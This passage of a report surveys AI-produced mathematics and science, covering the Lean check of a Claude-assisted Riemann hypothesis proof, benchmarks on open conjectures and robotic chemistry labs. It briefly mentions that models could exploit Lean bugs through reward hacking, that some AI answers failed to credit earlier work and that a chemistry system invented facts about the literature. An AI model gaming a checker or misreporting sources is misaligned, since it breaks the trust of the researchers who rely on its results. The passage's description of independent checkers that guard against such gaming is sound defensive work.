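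The only evidence for this division of credit is Alpöge's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He posted the note the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, but he called the timing "horrible" and denied that the share sale was the reason for it. Few mathematicians would willingly admit that they don't understand their own proof, which makes his admission more believable, but it also makes Claude look better. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on his account.

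### Checking the proof

Alpöge's code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. On 21 November, one day after he released it, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through all four conditions.

The formal statement came from Mathlib, and specialists had already examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen wording to make the proof easier. In words, Mathlib's version is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition of ζ matters as much as this statement. If it covered only values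 of s with a real part above 1, where the original sum is finite, the hypothesis would be trivially true because the zeta function has no zeros there.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. To check that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used nothing except Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that this statement matched Alpöge's theorem.

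The proof also had to be valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians use without thinking about it. One is that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Another, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4.

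Lean's kernel accepted every file, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. One of them, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to occur in several versions of the kernel. Independent checkers matter even more for AI proofs, because a model could learn to exploit a bug in Lean through reward hacking.

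Lean is also a programming language, so its files can run code while they compile, and malicious code could interfere with the check. The volunteers therefore ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any code.

Different programs could still share a flaw if the logic behind all of them were faulty. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Gödel's work makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

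This is far stronger evidence than mathematicians usually have for a new theorem. Getting it took one day, compared with eleven years for Hales's project, mainly because Claude and Alpöge had already translated the whole argument into Lean. Hales's project had to do that translation itself.

### Which generalised form the proof covers

The 21 November certification covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains five theorems, which together state the original hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all five and published an explanation of why their formal statements are the right ones.

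A Dirichlet L-function is a version of the zeta function in which each term has a coefficient from a repeating pattern, a Dirichlet character. With the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, the function is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ...

This function helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The generalised hypothesis is that, for every such function, all the zeros with a real part between 0 and 1 have a real part of 1/2.

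Many published theorems assume a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an unproved assumption. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers is always correct if this version holds. Some other theorems need the extended Riemann hypothesis, which usually means the corresponding claim for number systems that include roots such as √2. Those theorems are still conditional, though Alpöge expects to prove the extended hypothesis "with more time".

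### A shorter proof and an unfinished guide

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a shorter proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein's team ran the compact edition through Lean's kernel and five independent checkers, and all accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reached the same result separately.

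The proof therefore needed only a small fraction of the original 17 million lines, so the length of a machine-written proof is a poor measure of its difficulty. At 40 lines a page, the compact edition would still fill 1,900 pages, and Lean code is much harder to read than an ordinary paper. Some news reports gave the length of a written version as 250,000 pages. Alpöge had put that figure in a footnote but later said it was a joke, according to Hürriyet's *Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyuran Levent Alpöge*. He also accepted criticism that his Lean code was untidy and contained unnecessary material.

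Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates for Dirichlet characters and a main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see the overall plan from the guide, but would still have to trust the Lean code for the hardest part.

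The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account of the proof, so the institute cannot award the prize before December 2028 unless it changes its rules. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

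### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Alpöge released only code. In a 6 October study, Anders Hansen's team found that OpenAI's code does not correspond to the argument in its paper. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That is possible, since a theorem can have many proofs, but if the paper's proof differs from the one in Lean, the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is correct. A mathematician could spend months trying to understand a step that is wrong, even though the theorem is true. All four of Buzzard's conditions can still hold, because they concern only the code. Anyone who publishes a paper alongside Lean code therefore needs a separate check that each important step in the paper corresponds to something in the code.

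A check can also be incomplete because part of the proof is missing. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI had left open. They claim that a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate, a file of computed results, which they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared in late November. At that point, outsiders could not complete the check, so the claim had much weaker support than the Riemann proof.

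### Meaning, importance and understanding

When a proof meets all four conditions, people can be almost certain that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. For the Riemann hypothesis, that settles nearly every question about the result, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone proved it. The meaning of a result is harder to settle when whoever proves it also chooses the statement, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem.

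Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is important. Its kernel would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks the proof that A and B can be swapped, and a model could produce millions of correct theorems that nobody has any use for.

No one has to understand a proof to check it. The mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem about which he had "small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin's team did not fully understand the proof, but they verified it with only minor corrections and simplified it, according to slides published by Lean (2026). Scholze and his co-author, however, had devised the argument and could explain its purpose. Nobody can yet do that for the whole Riemann proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford said no human fully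 understood it. Mathematicians can already use the theorem in their own work, but they will have to learn why the proof works before they can adapt its method to the extended hypothesis without relying on an AI system.

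## Success rates on samples of open problems

To measure how often AI systems solve open problems, researchers have to fix a list of problems before the first attempt and report every result, including the failures. Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that this rarely happens (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Companies announce their successes but often leave out the number of attempts, the cost, and how much mathematicians helped.

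Even honest reporting of failures can mislead if someone chooses which problems to count after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem, and a company tries 100 problems in each of five fields. The model will solve about five per field on average, but typically seven or eight in its luckiest field. If the company reports only that field, the success rate will look about 50% higher than it is. Dropping failed problems from the list because they now seem badly worded also inflates the rate.

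### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, October 2026) has the broadest sample, drawn from conjectures in recent papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. Language models filtered out conjectures that somebody had already settled, leaving 1,924. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so papers with many conjectures counted no more than papers with one.

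Each conjecture went through up to three passes. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper, could search the web, and had to return a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "unresolved". Unresolved conjectures went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro along with the first attempt, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro with both earlier attempts. Nobody gave the models hints about particular problems. The median costs of the three passes were $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71.

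The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (62.5%), with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. In the third pass, which included only conjectures that two earlier attempts had failed to answer, proofs outnumbered counterexamples 11 to 6.

Some of the counterexamples were trivial. The model's counterexample to one conjecture in number theory was the trivial group, which has only one element, and its counterexample to another conjecture was a graph with a single point. Mathematicians often state their assumptions elsewhere in a paper or expect specialists to know them, so a conjecture taken literally may be false in a way that does not interest its authors. For example, someone who writes that every prime number is odd probably means every prime above 2. Models asked to review the counterexamples from the first two passes rated about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would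 be on a specialist's standard list of things to try.

Some of the proofs were not new either. Mathematicians had already settled nine of the conjectures in later papers, although the model gave an independent argument for three of those.

No expert checked the answers. A new copy of the model that produced each answer reviewed it, and about 105 answers (84%) passed, just over half the sample. But a copy may miss the same errors as the original. The 62.5% is therefore the share of conjectures the models claimed to have answered, and only an upper limit on the share they solved in these runs. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate of newly solved problems. The sampling error, about 7 percentage points either way, is small compared with the uncertainty about how many answers are correct.

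A conjecture in a new paper may be one that its authors never seriously tried to prove, so even a confirmed rate of 50% would not mean that AI systems could solve half of the famous open problems.

### OEIS Open

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, August 2026) accepted only proofs in Lean, so its results did not rely on a model's judgement. The test consists of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Models could resolve a conjecture by proving or disproving it, and they worked without human help or internet access. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%.

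These conjectures were unusually suitable for machines. A Google DeepMind team had asked its model Gemini to select them from 2,649 open conjectures, avoiding famous problems and favoring good candidates for automated proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so many have probably received little attention.

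An AI agent translated the conjectures into Lean, and Adamczewski expects that at least some of the formal statements do not match the originals. A different proof checker rejected five of Opus 4.8's solutions because of an unusual defect in the formal statements and accepted two that the first checker had been unable to finish checking, so the total fell from 147 to 144.

The success rate rose by only roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, raising the rate from 44% to 64% would require a spending limit of about $20,000 per conjecture.

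### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom's own test is much harder. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to produce a Lean proof without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

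Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, but its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. But the attempt cost $405 because the software tracking its spending used an older model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. Counting it would have raised the score to 4%.

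They also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it solved five of the 68 conjectures (7%) at least once. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. In most cases, then, a few more tries at the same problem made little difference.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of manuscripts. The 25% is not comparable with the 3%, even though the list is the same, because nobody recorded all the failed attempts outside Epoch AI or what they cost. It does suggest that the newest systems can solve far more than 3% with more resources.

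### When an "open" problem already has an answer

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, attempted 700 Erdős problems in a study from early 2026. It solved four open ones (0.6%) by itself, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Some problems listed as open already have published solutions, and GPT-5 found ten such problems in October 2025.

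This is less surprising given what "open" means on Bloom's website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that it roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Erdős posed his problems across many publications, and other people may have solved some without knowing he had asked. Other lists have the same difficulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one after its compilers found the answer in the literature.

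Finding a forgotten solution is useful to mathematicians, but it is evidence that a model can search well, not that it can solve new problems. The two can be hard to tell apart because a model may have read a proof during training and reproduce it without naming the source, and Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Jenne and colleagues describe a similar problem in First Proof, a test with research questions whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. Several AI answers gave so little credit to earlier work that they would have counted as plagiarism if a human had written them.

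How researchers count partial answers also affects the success rate. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, resolved 9 of 353 formal statements about Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four. Its other results included solutions to one part of a problem or to a variant.

### Problems that specialists chose

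In *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists or groups proposed 18 research projects, some with several problems. To their knowledge, nobody had solved them, and a solution would be publishable. The QED system uses separate agents to plan, write and check proofs. It received only the problem statements, had no human help during the runs, and solved five of the projects (28%). Each successful run cost between about $50 and $1,000. Specialists confirmed that all five solutions were correct and original, and compared three of them to papers in established specialist journals.

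With only 18 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 53%. The result also depends on the mix of problems. Some came from the specialists' current research, while others were well-known problems that many people had tried and failed to solve, including two in operator algebra that QED also failed to solve.

The system around the model mattered. An and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro five independent attempts at each of two problems that QED had solved, and all ten failed. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 as the checker, QED accepted only 17 of its 214 candidate proofs, and the specialists agreed with all 17 acceptances.

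Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, chose open problems both automatically and by hand in one field, Banach space theory. The field studies collections of vectors, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length. They first built a system that used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex to search arXiv papers for unanswered questions that looked narrow enough to attack, and then to try to answer them. Many of the claimed solutions survived human checking, so the researchers then tried problems that specialists considered substantial.

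The July 2026 paper presents AI proofs for five of these harder problems. One of its authors proposed one of the problems, and two other mathematicians proposed the other four. One of the five had already appeared on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians ask each other research questions. The models produced the arguments without mathematical hints, and the authors checked, corrected and edited them without using Lean. The write-up of one problem is about 50 pages long.

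An automatic search can find many more questions than a few specialists can, and it does not favour problems whose solutions would make a good story. But it tends to find minor open questions, and known results may already answer some of them. The problems that specialists chose are better evidence that AI systems can do significant mathematics, but they cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because Acuaviva and Acuaviva selected which results to present.

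### Why the rates differ

| Sample | Selection | Budget or cost per problem | Human help | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenne and colleagues: 200 recent conjectures | Random | About $3 for all three passes | None | Another copy of the model | 62.5% answered, unconfirmed |
| Adamczewski: 492 conjectures about sequences | By Gemini, avoiding famous problems | Up to $50 | None | Lean | 30% |
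| Adamczewski: 100 of the 492 | Random | Up to $200 | None | Lean | 44% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom: 68 Erdős conjectures | By Bloom, for difficulty and interest | Up to $300 | None | Lean | 3% |
| Aletheia: 700 Erdős problems | Marked as open on Bloom's website | Unstated | None while solving | Unstated | 0.6% |
| An and colleagues: 18 research projects | By specialists | $50 to $1,000 for each success | None while solving | Experts | 28% |
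| Acuaviva and Acuaviva: five harder Banach space problems | By specialists | Unstated | Corrections and editing afterwards | The authors | Selected successes, so no rate |

Differences in problem difficulty probably explain most of the spread in success rates. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the sequence conjectures with a $200 limit and none of Bloom's 68 problems with a $300 limit. Both tests required Lean proofs, so neither a smaller budget nor a different standard of proof can explain the drop.

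Lean may still account for part of it, because some mathematics is much harder to formalise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof needed. A model could have the right idea for an Erdős problem but run out of money while translating it into Lean. By contrast, Jenne and colleagues counted any claimed answer, so their 62.5% includes answers that an expert would reject.

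Success rates also depend on when the model was released. AlphaProof Nexus, which used a Gemini model released in February 2026, resolved 9% of the 492 sequence conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, resolved 30% at a similar cost per solution, with a much simpler harness. Aletheia's 0.6% comes from early 2026 and is a poor guide to the systems available at the end of the year.

### What the samples leave out

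None of these studies gave mathematicians the same problems under the same limits. A budget of $300 would pay for less than a day of many mathematicians' time, and few could solve even one of Bloom's 68 conjectures in a day. But a mathematician who works on one problem for years may solve it after thousands of cheap AI attempts have failed. An AI success rate by itself therefore cannot show whether AI systems are better than people at solving open problems.

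The samples also contain only problems that somebody has already stated, so they don't measure the ability to find the right question, which is much of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. Their test gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would often value that result highly.

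Building a theory is even harder to test. It usually involves new definitions that make many separate problems easier to understand. In the random-conjecture study, 340 of the models' 410 responses across the three passes contained no new definition. This is weak evidence about what the models could do, because the researchers had asked for answers to particular conjectures, not for theories. A fair test would have to judge a definition by how useful it proved to other mathematicians, which could take decades.

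## AI in laboratory and theoretical science

Unlike a mathematician checking a short proof at her desk, a chemist has to run a reaction to find out whether it works. Experimental research is therefore a cycle in which scientists choose a question, propose a hypothesis, run an experiment, analyse the results, revise the hypothesis and usually start again. AI systems can now help with every step, but checking their work requires far more resources at some steps than at others.

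| Step | What AI systems do | What checking involves |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Search papers for gaps and propose topics | Specialists search for earlier work, which takes hours or days, but the importance of a topic may not be clear for years |
| Hypothesis | Suggest a cause, a molecule or a reaction | Comparison with known data is cheap, but a real test needs an experiment |
| Experiment | Write the plan and control robots | People can review a plan in hours, while running it takes materials, machines and days or more |
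| Analysis | Identify products, fit curves and write code | Rerunning the code is cheap, but a doubtful measurement has to be repeated |
| Revised hypothesis | Explain a failure and plan the next round | Another trip round the loop |

In mathematics, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on decades-old open problems, because each check takes almost no time or money. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, writes that AI has sped up the design of new molecules, but that a lack of ideas was never the bottleneck.

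Experiments are also noisy, whereas a proof checker gives the same answer every time. Suppose a reaction's yield varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a new recipe raises the average yield by 5 points. A chemist would need about 63 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Noise also produces false positives in large screens. If each of 384 useless recipes has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about 19 of them will.

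A failed experiment is also hard to interpret. When Lean rejects a proof, the proof needs fixing, but a reaction could fail because of a wrong hypothesis, an impure chemical or a blocked pipette. Sometimes the plan is impossible to carry out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design mixtures for a robotic laboratory. Given access to new ingredients, the model included so many that it set the amount of water to a negative number. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the laboratory ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume.

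### AlphaFold and the prediction of protein shapes

The best-known scientific AI system is AlphaFold, which DeepMind announced in 2020. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold quickly predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids, while working it out by experiment can take months or years.

AlphaFold gets many of its clues about a protein's shape by comparing versions of the protein that evolved in different species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network, trained on shapes that scientists had measured, uses these clues to predict the atoms' positions. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel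 Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. It gives confidence scores with its predictions, and Jumper told Fortune (2024) that researchers had found that these scores correlate highly with accuracy. A biologist can therefore rely on the parts of a prediction with high scores and use experiments to check the rest. She might use a predicted shape to decide which part of a protein to alter, or to interpret a blurred microscope image.

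The system was still inaccurate for "intrinsically disordered" proteins, which take on a definite shape only when another molecule is present. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, has since announced a more powerful model but is keeping it private, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. Outside scientists can only guess how it works and cannot easily test where it fails.

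Nobody can work out a large protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so AlphaFold outperforms every unaided human at this task. A more meaningful comparison is with laboratory instruments, which scientists still use to check AlphaFold's predictions. Predicting a protein's shape is also only a small part of the research process. AlphaFold cannot determine which protein causes a disease, or whether a drug that fits the protein will be safe to take.

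### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023, Google DeepMind similarly claimed that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which it described as "800 years' worth of knowledge", according to The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI discovers ‘800 years’ worth of knowledge’*. Roughly 380,000 of them were supposed to be stable enough to be promising materials.

Stability here is a comparison of energies:

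ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best alternative),

where the best alternative is the lowest-energy mixture of other substances that contains the same elements in the same proportions. If ΔE is negative, the crystal has no tendency to break down into that mixture. Suppose a crystal has an energy of −1.00 units per atom and its best known alternative has −0.97. It counts as stable, but only until someone finds an alternative with −1.02. This is largely why 2.2 million shrank to 380,000. The new crystals were stable compared with the substances already known, but many of them were unstable compared with one another.

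GNoME generated candidates by modifying known crystals and by starting from chemical formulas alone. Neural networks picked the most promising, slower physics calculations tested those, and the results became training data for the next round. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind’s new AI tool helped create more than 700 new materials* (2023) reports that the precision of the predictions rose from around 5% to over 80% for the first method and 33% for the second. These figures measure agreement with the physics calculations, not with experiments. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the crystals, which is good evidence that some of the predictions are right. But that is only about 0.2% of the 380,000 predicted crystals, and nobody has tried to make most of the others.

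The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which are impractical for batteries. They also objected to the word "material", which they thought should mean a compound with some demonstrated use. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of crystals that other laboratories had made. Both sides can be right, because a stable crystal may have no use. But the criticism undermines the "800 years" claim, since most of the work in finding a new material comes after someone has listed the candidates.

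The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make new materials. Its software chose a recipe for each target, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The software then identified the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that appears when a crystal scatters X-rays. If the target was missing, the system tried another recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), gives lower figures, 36 out of 57.

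Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined all the products the A-Lab team had counted as successes and concluded in 2024 that none of them was new. The main problem was that the predictions did not account for disorder. They gave every element its own places in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same places at random. The disordered version can have nearly the same X-ray pattern as the ordered one, and chemists often already know it. Leeman and colleagues thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

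Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a human could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which mixed and heated hundreds of samples without help, but a weaker defence of the claim to have made new materials, which depended on the analysis. Faulty analysis is especially harmful in an automatic loop because the system will treat a failure as a success and plan its next experiments accordingly.

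Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME work, later co-founded Periodic Labs, which wants AI systems to run their own laboratories. The company started in 2025 with $300 million, according to Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025). His co-founder, Liam Fedus, thinks that models trained on the internet will run out of things to learn from it, and that "in order to do science, you have to do real science".

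### A new reaction in 31 days

The A-Lab worked on targets that people gave it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind and the chemistry company Molecule.one tested whether AI could also choose what to look for. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's system of chemistry models, which controls a robotic laboratory. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says that the two systems "conceived and validated" a new chemical process in 31 days. In a preprint, the companies call the discovery "near autonomous".

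Work began on 2 October. According to IT之家, the researchers asked for valuable new reagents that would make new kinds of reaction possible. They also wanted a one-pot method, in which every step takes place in the same container, because that is cheaper. Within three days the system produced an idea and a detailed plan. The plan was to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that a carbon-carbon bond would join two building blocks common in drugs. Chemists call this kind of precise change skeletal editing. It is useful because it lets them alter the core of a molecule without rebuilding the whole thing.

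On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two different starting compounds. Human chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. After another six days, Maria's models had finished analysing the results. Some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen atom was still there.

The chemists examined the products and found the cause. Two ingredients used in almost all of the 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had noticed beforehand. One experiment had left out this combination, and it had worked.

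After running some tests of their own, the chemists asked Gemini and Maria to plan another round with a replacement ingredient and other changes. This time 37 of 96 attempts (39%) succeeded. In a final test of the one-pot method, six of seven reactions gave the intended product. By 1 November, the team had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

A failed experiment can be ambiguous. The idea behind the first round was right, but a system that judged it by the almost 400 failures might have abandoned it. A chemist had to investigate to determine that the fault was in an ingredient rather than the idea. However, a person might never have planned all 384 experiments, including the one that worked.

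Eight days passed between Maria's plan and the analysed results, and most of that time must have gone on preparation, waiting and measurement. Molecule.one (2025) reported that its laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week, and at that rate the robots would have finished the 384 reactions in under six hours. Planning instantly instead of in 30 minutes would have saved almost nothing.

The results call for some caution because the final test included only seven reactions, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 42% to nearly 100%. The 37 successes came from a variety of conditions, so 39% is not the chance that the finished method will work for another chemist. Both companies benefit from favourable publicity about autonomous chemistry, but they disclosed embarrassing details, including that the AI had misinterpreted papers it cited. РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає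 "інопланетну науку"*, a Ukrainian report based on Molecule.one's account, says that the system invented facts when it analysed the literature, and that the researchers consider it too early to give AI full control of experiments.

Molecule.one had run a similar project with OpenAI, announced in June 2026. GPT-5.4 chose Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-based reaction used to attach rings of carbon atoms to nitrogen, and suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that Maria ran 10,080 reactions and that the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Human chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with different equipment, so the evidence does not depend only on the robots' measurements. They tested 14 pairs of starting compounds and got higher yields in 11. If TEMPO made no difference, a result at least that good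 would happen by luck about 3% of the time.

### When a discovery belongs to an AI

Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, said that in the June project people wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and made small corrections, while GPT-5.4 proposed the topic, the hypothesis and the second round. Accounts of the October reaction differ on who chose the goal. IT之家 reported that the AI decided to remove a nitrogen atom, but РБК-Україна reported that the researchers set that goal. If РБК-Україна is right, the AI found a method for solving a problem that the researchers had chosen.

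Credit is harder to assign when a model has been given other people's unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If so, the material Claude received may have already contained much of the discovery.

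The Copenhagen group's account does not rule out a real contribution by Claude. Scientists often discover things in data that colleagues have studied for years, and they get credit for what they add. Researchers could test whether Claude needed the group's findings by giving some copies of the model only the published literature and other copies the findings as well. If only the second set of copies identified the enzyme system, the group would deserve most of the credit. If both sets did, Claude would have a strong claim to an independent discovery, though the group might still have been first.

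OpenAI models helped produce a physics result in early 2026. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues were stuck on a conjecture about certain scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to collide in a particular way. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicists then spent a week working through the solution and checking it by hand.

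The physicists chose the problem and understood it well enough to state it precisely, but the models produced the answer and the proof. Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists and an OpenAI employee, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger was unsure whether his team had needed the help. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he said, or maybe they would never have got it.

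### Drugs designed with AI

A clinical trial is the slowest check on a new drug. How far any "AI-designed" drug has got in trials depends on how much of the design AI must do for the drug to count. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The resulting drug, rentosertib, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe.

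In a trial of rentosertib that Insilico and its partners published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging because the disease normally gets worse. But each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and a larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug works.

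Another drug, zasocitinib, has got further. In December 2025 the pharmaceutical company Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded as a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis in two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company normally applies for approval. Its designers used software that combined physics simulations with machine learning to choose among possible molecules. However, scientists already knew that the drug's target, a protein called TYK2, was important in psoriasis. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a successful drug, but weak evidence that AI can work out how to treat a disease.

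Faster design also shortens only part of drug development. If a disease takes a year to get noticeably worse, a trial has to follow patients for about a year to show that a drug slows it, whether a person or an AI designed the drug.

### A theory of quantum gravity without an experiment

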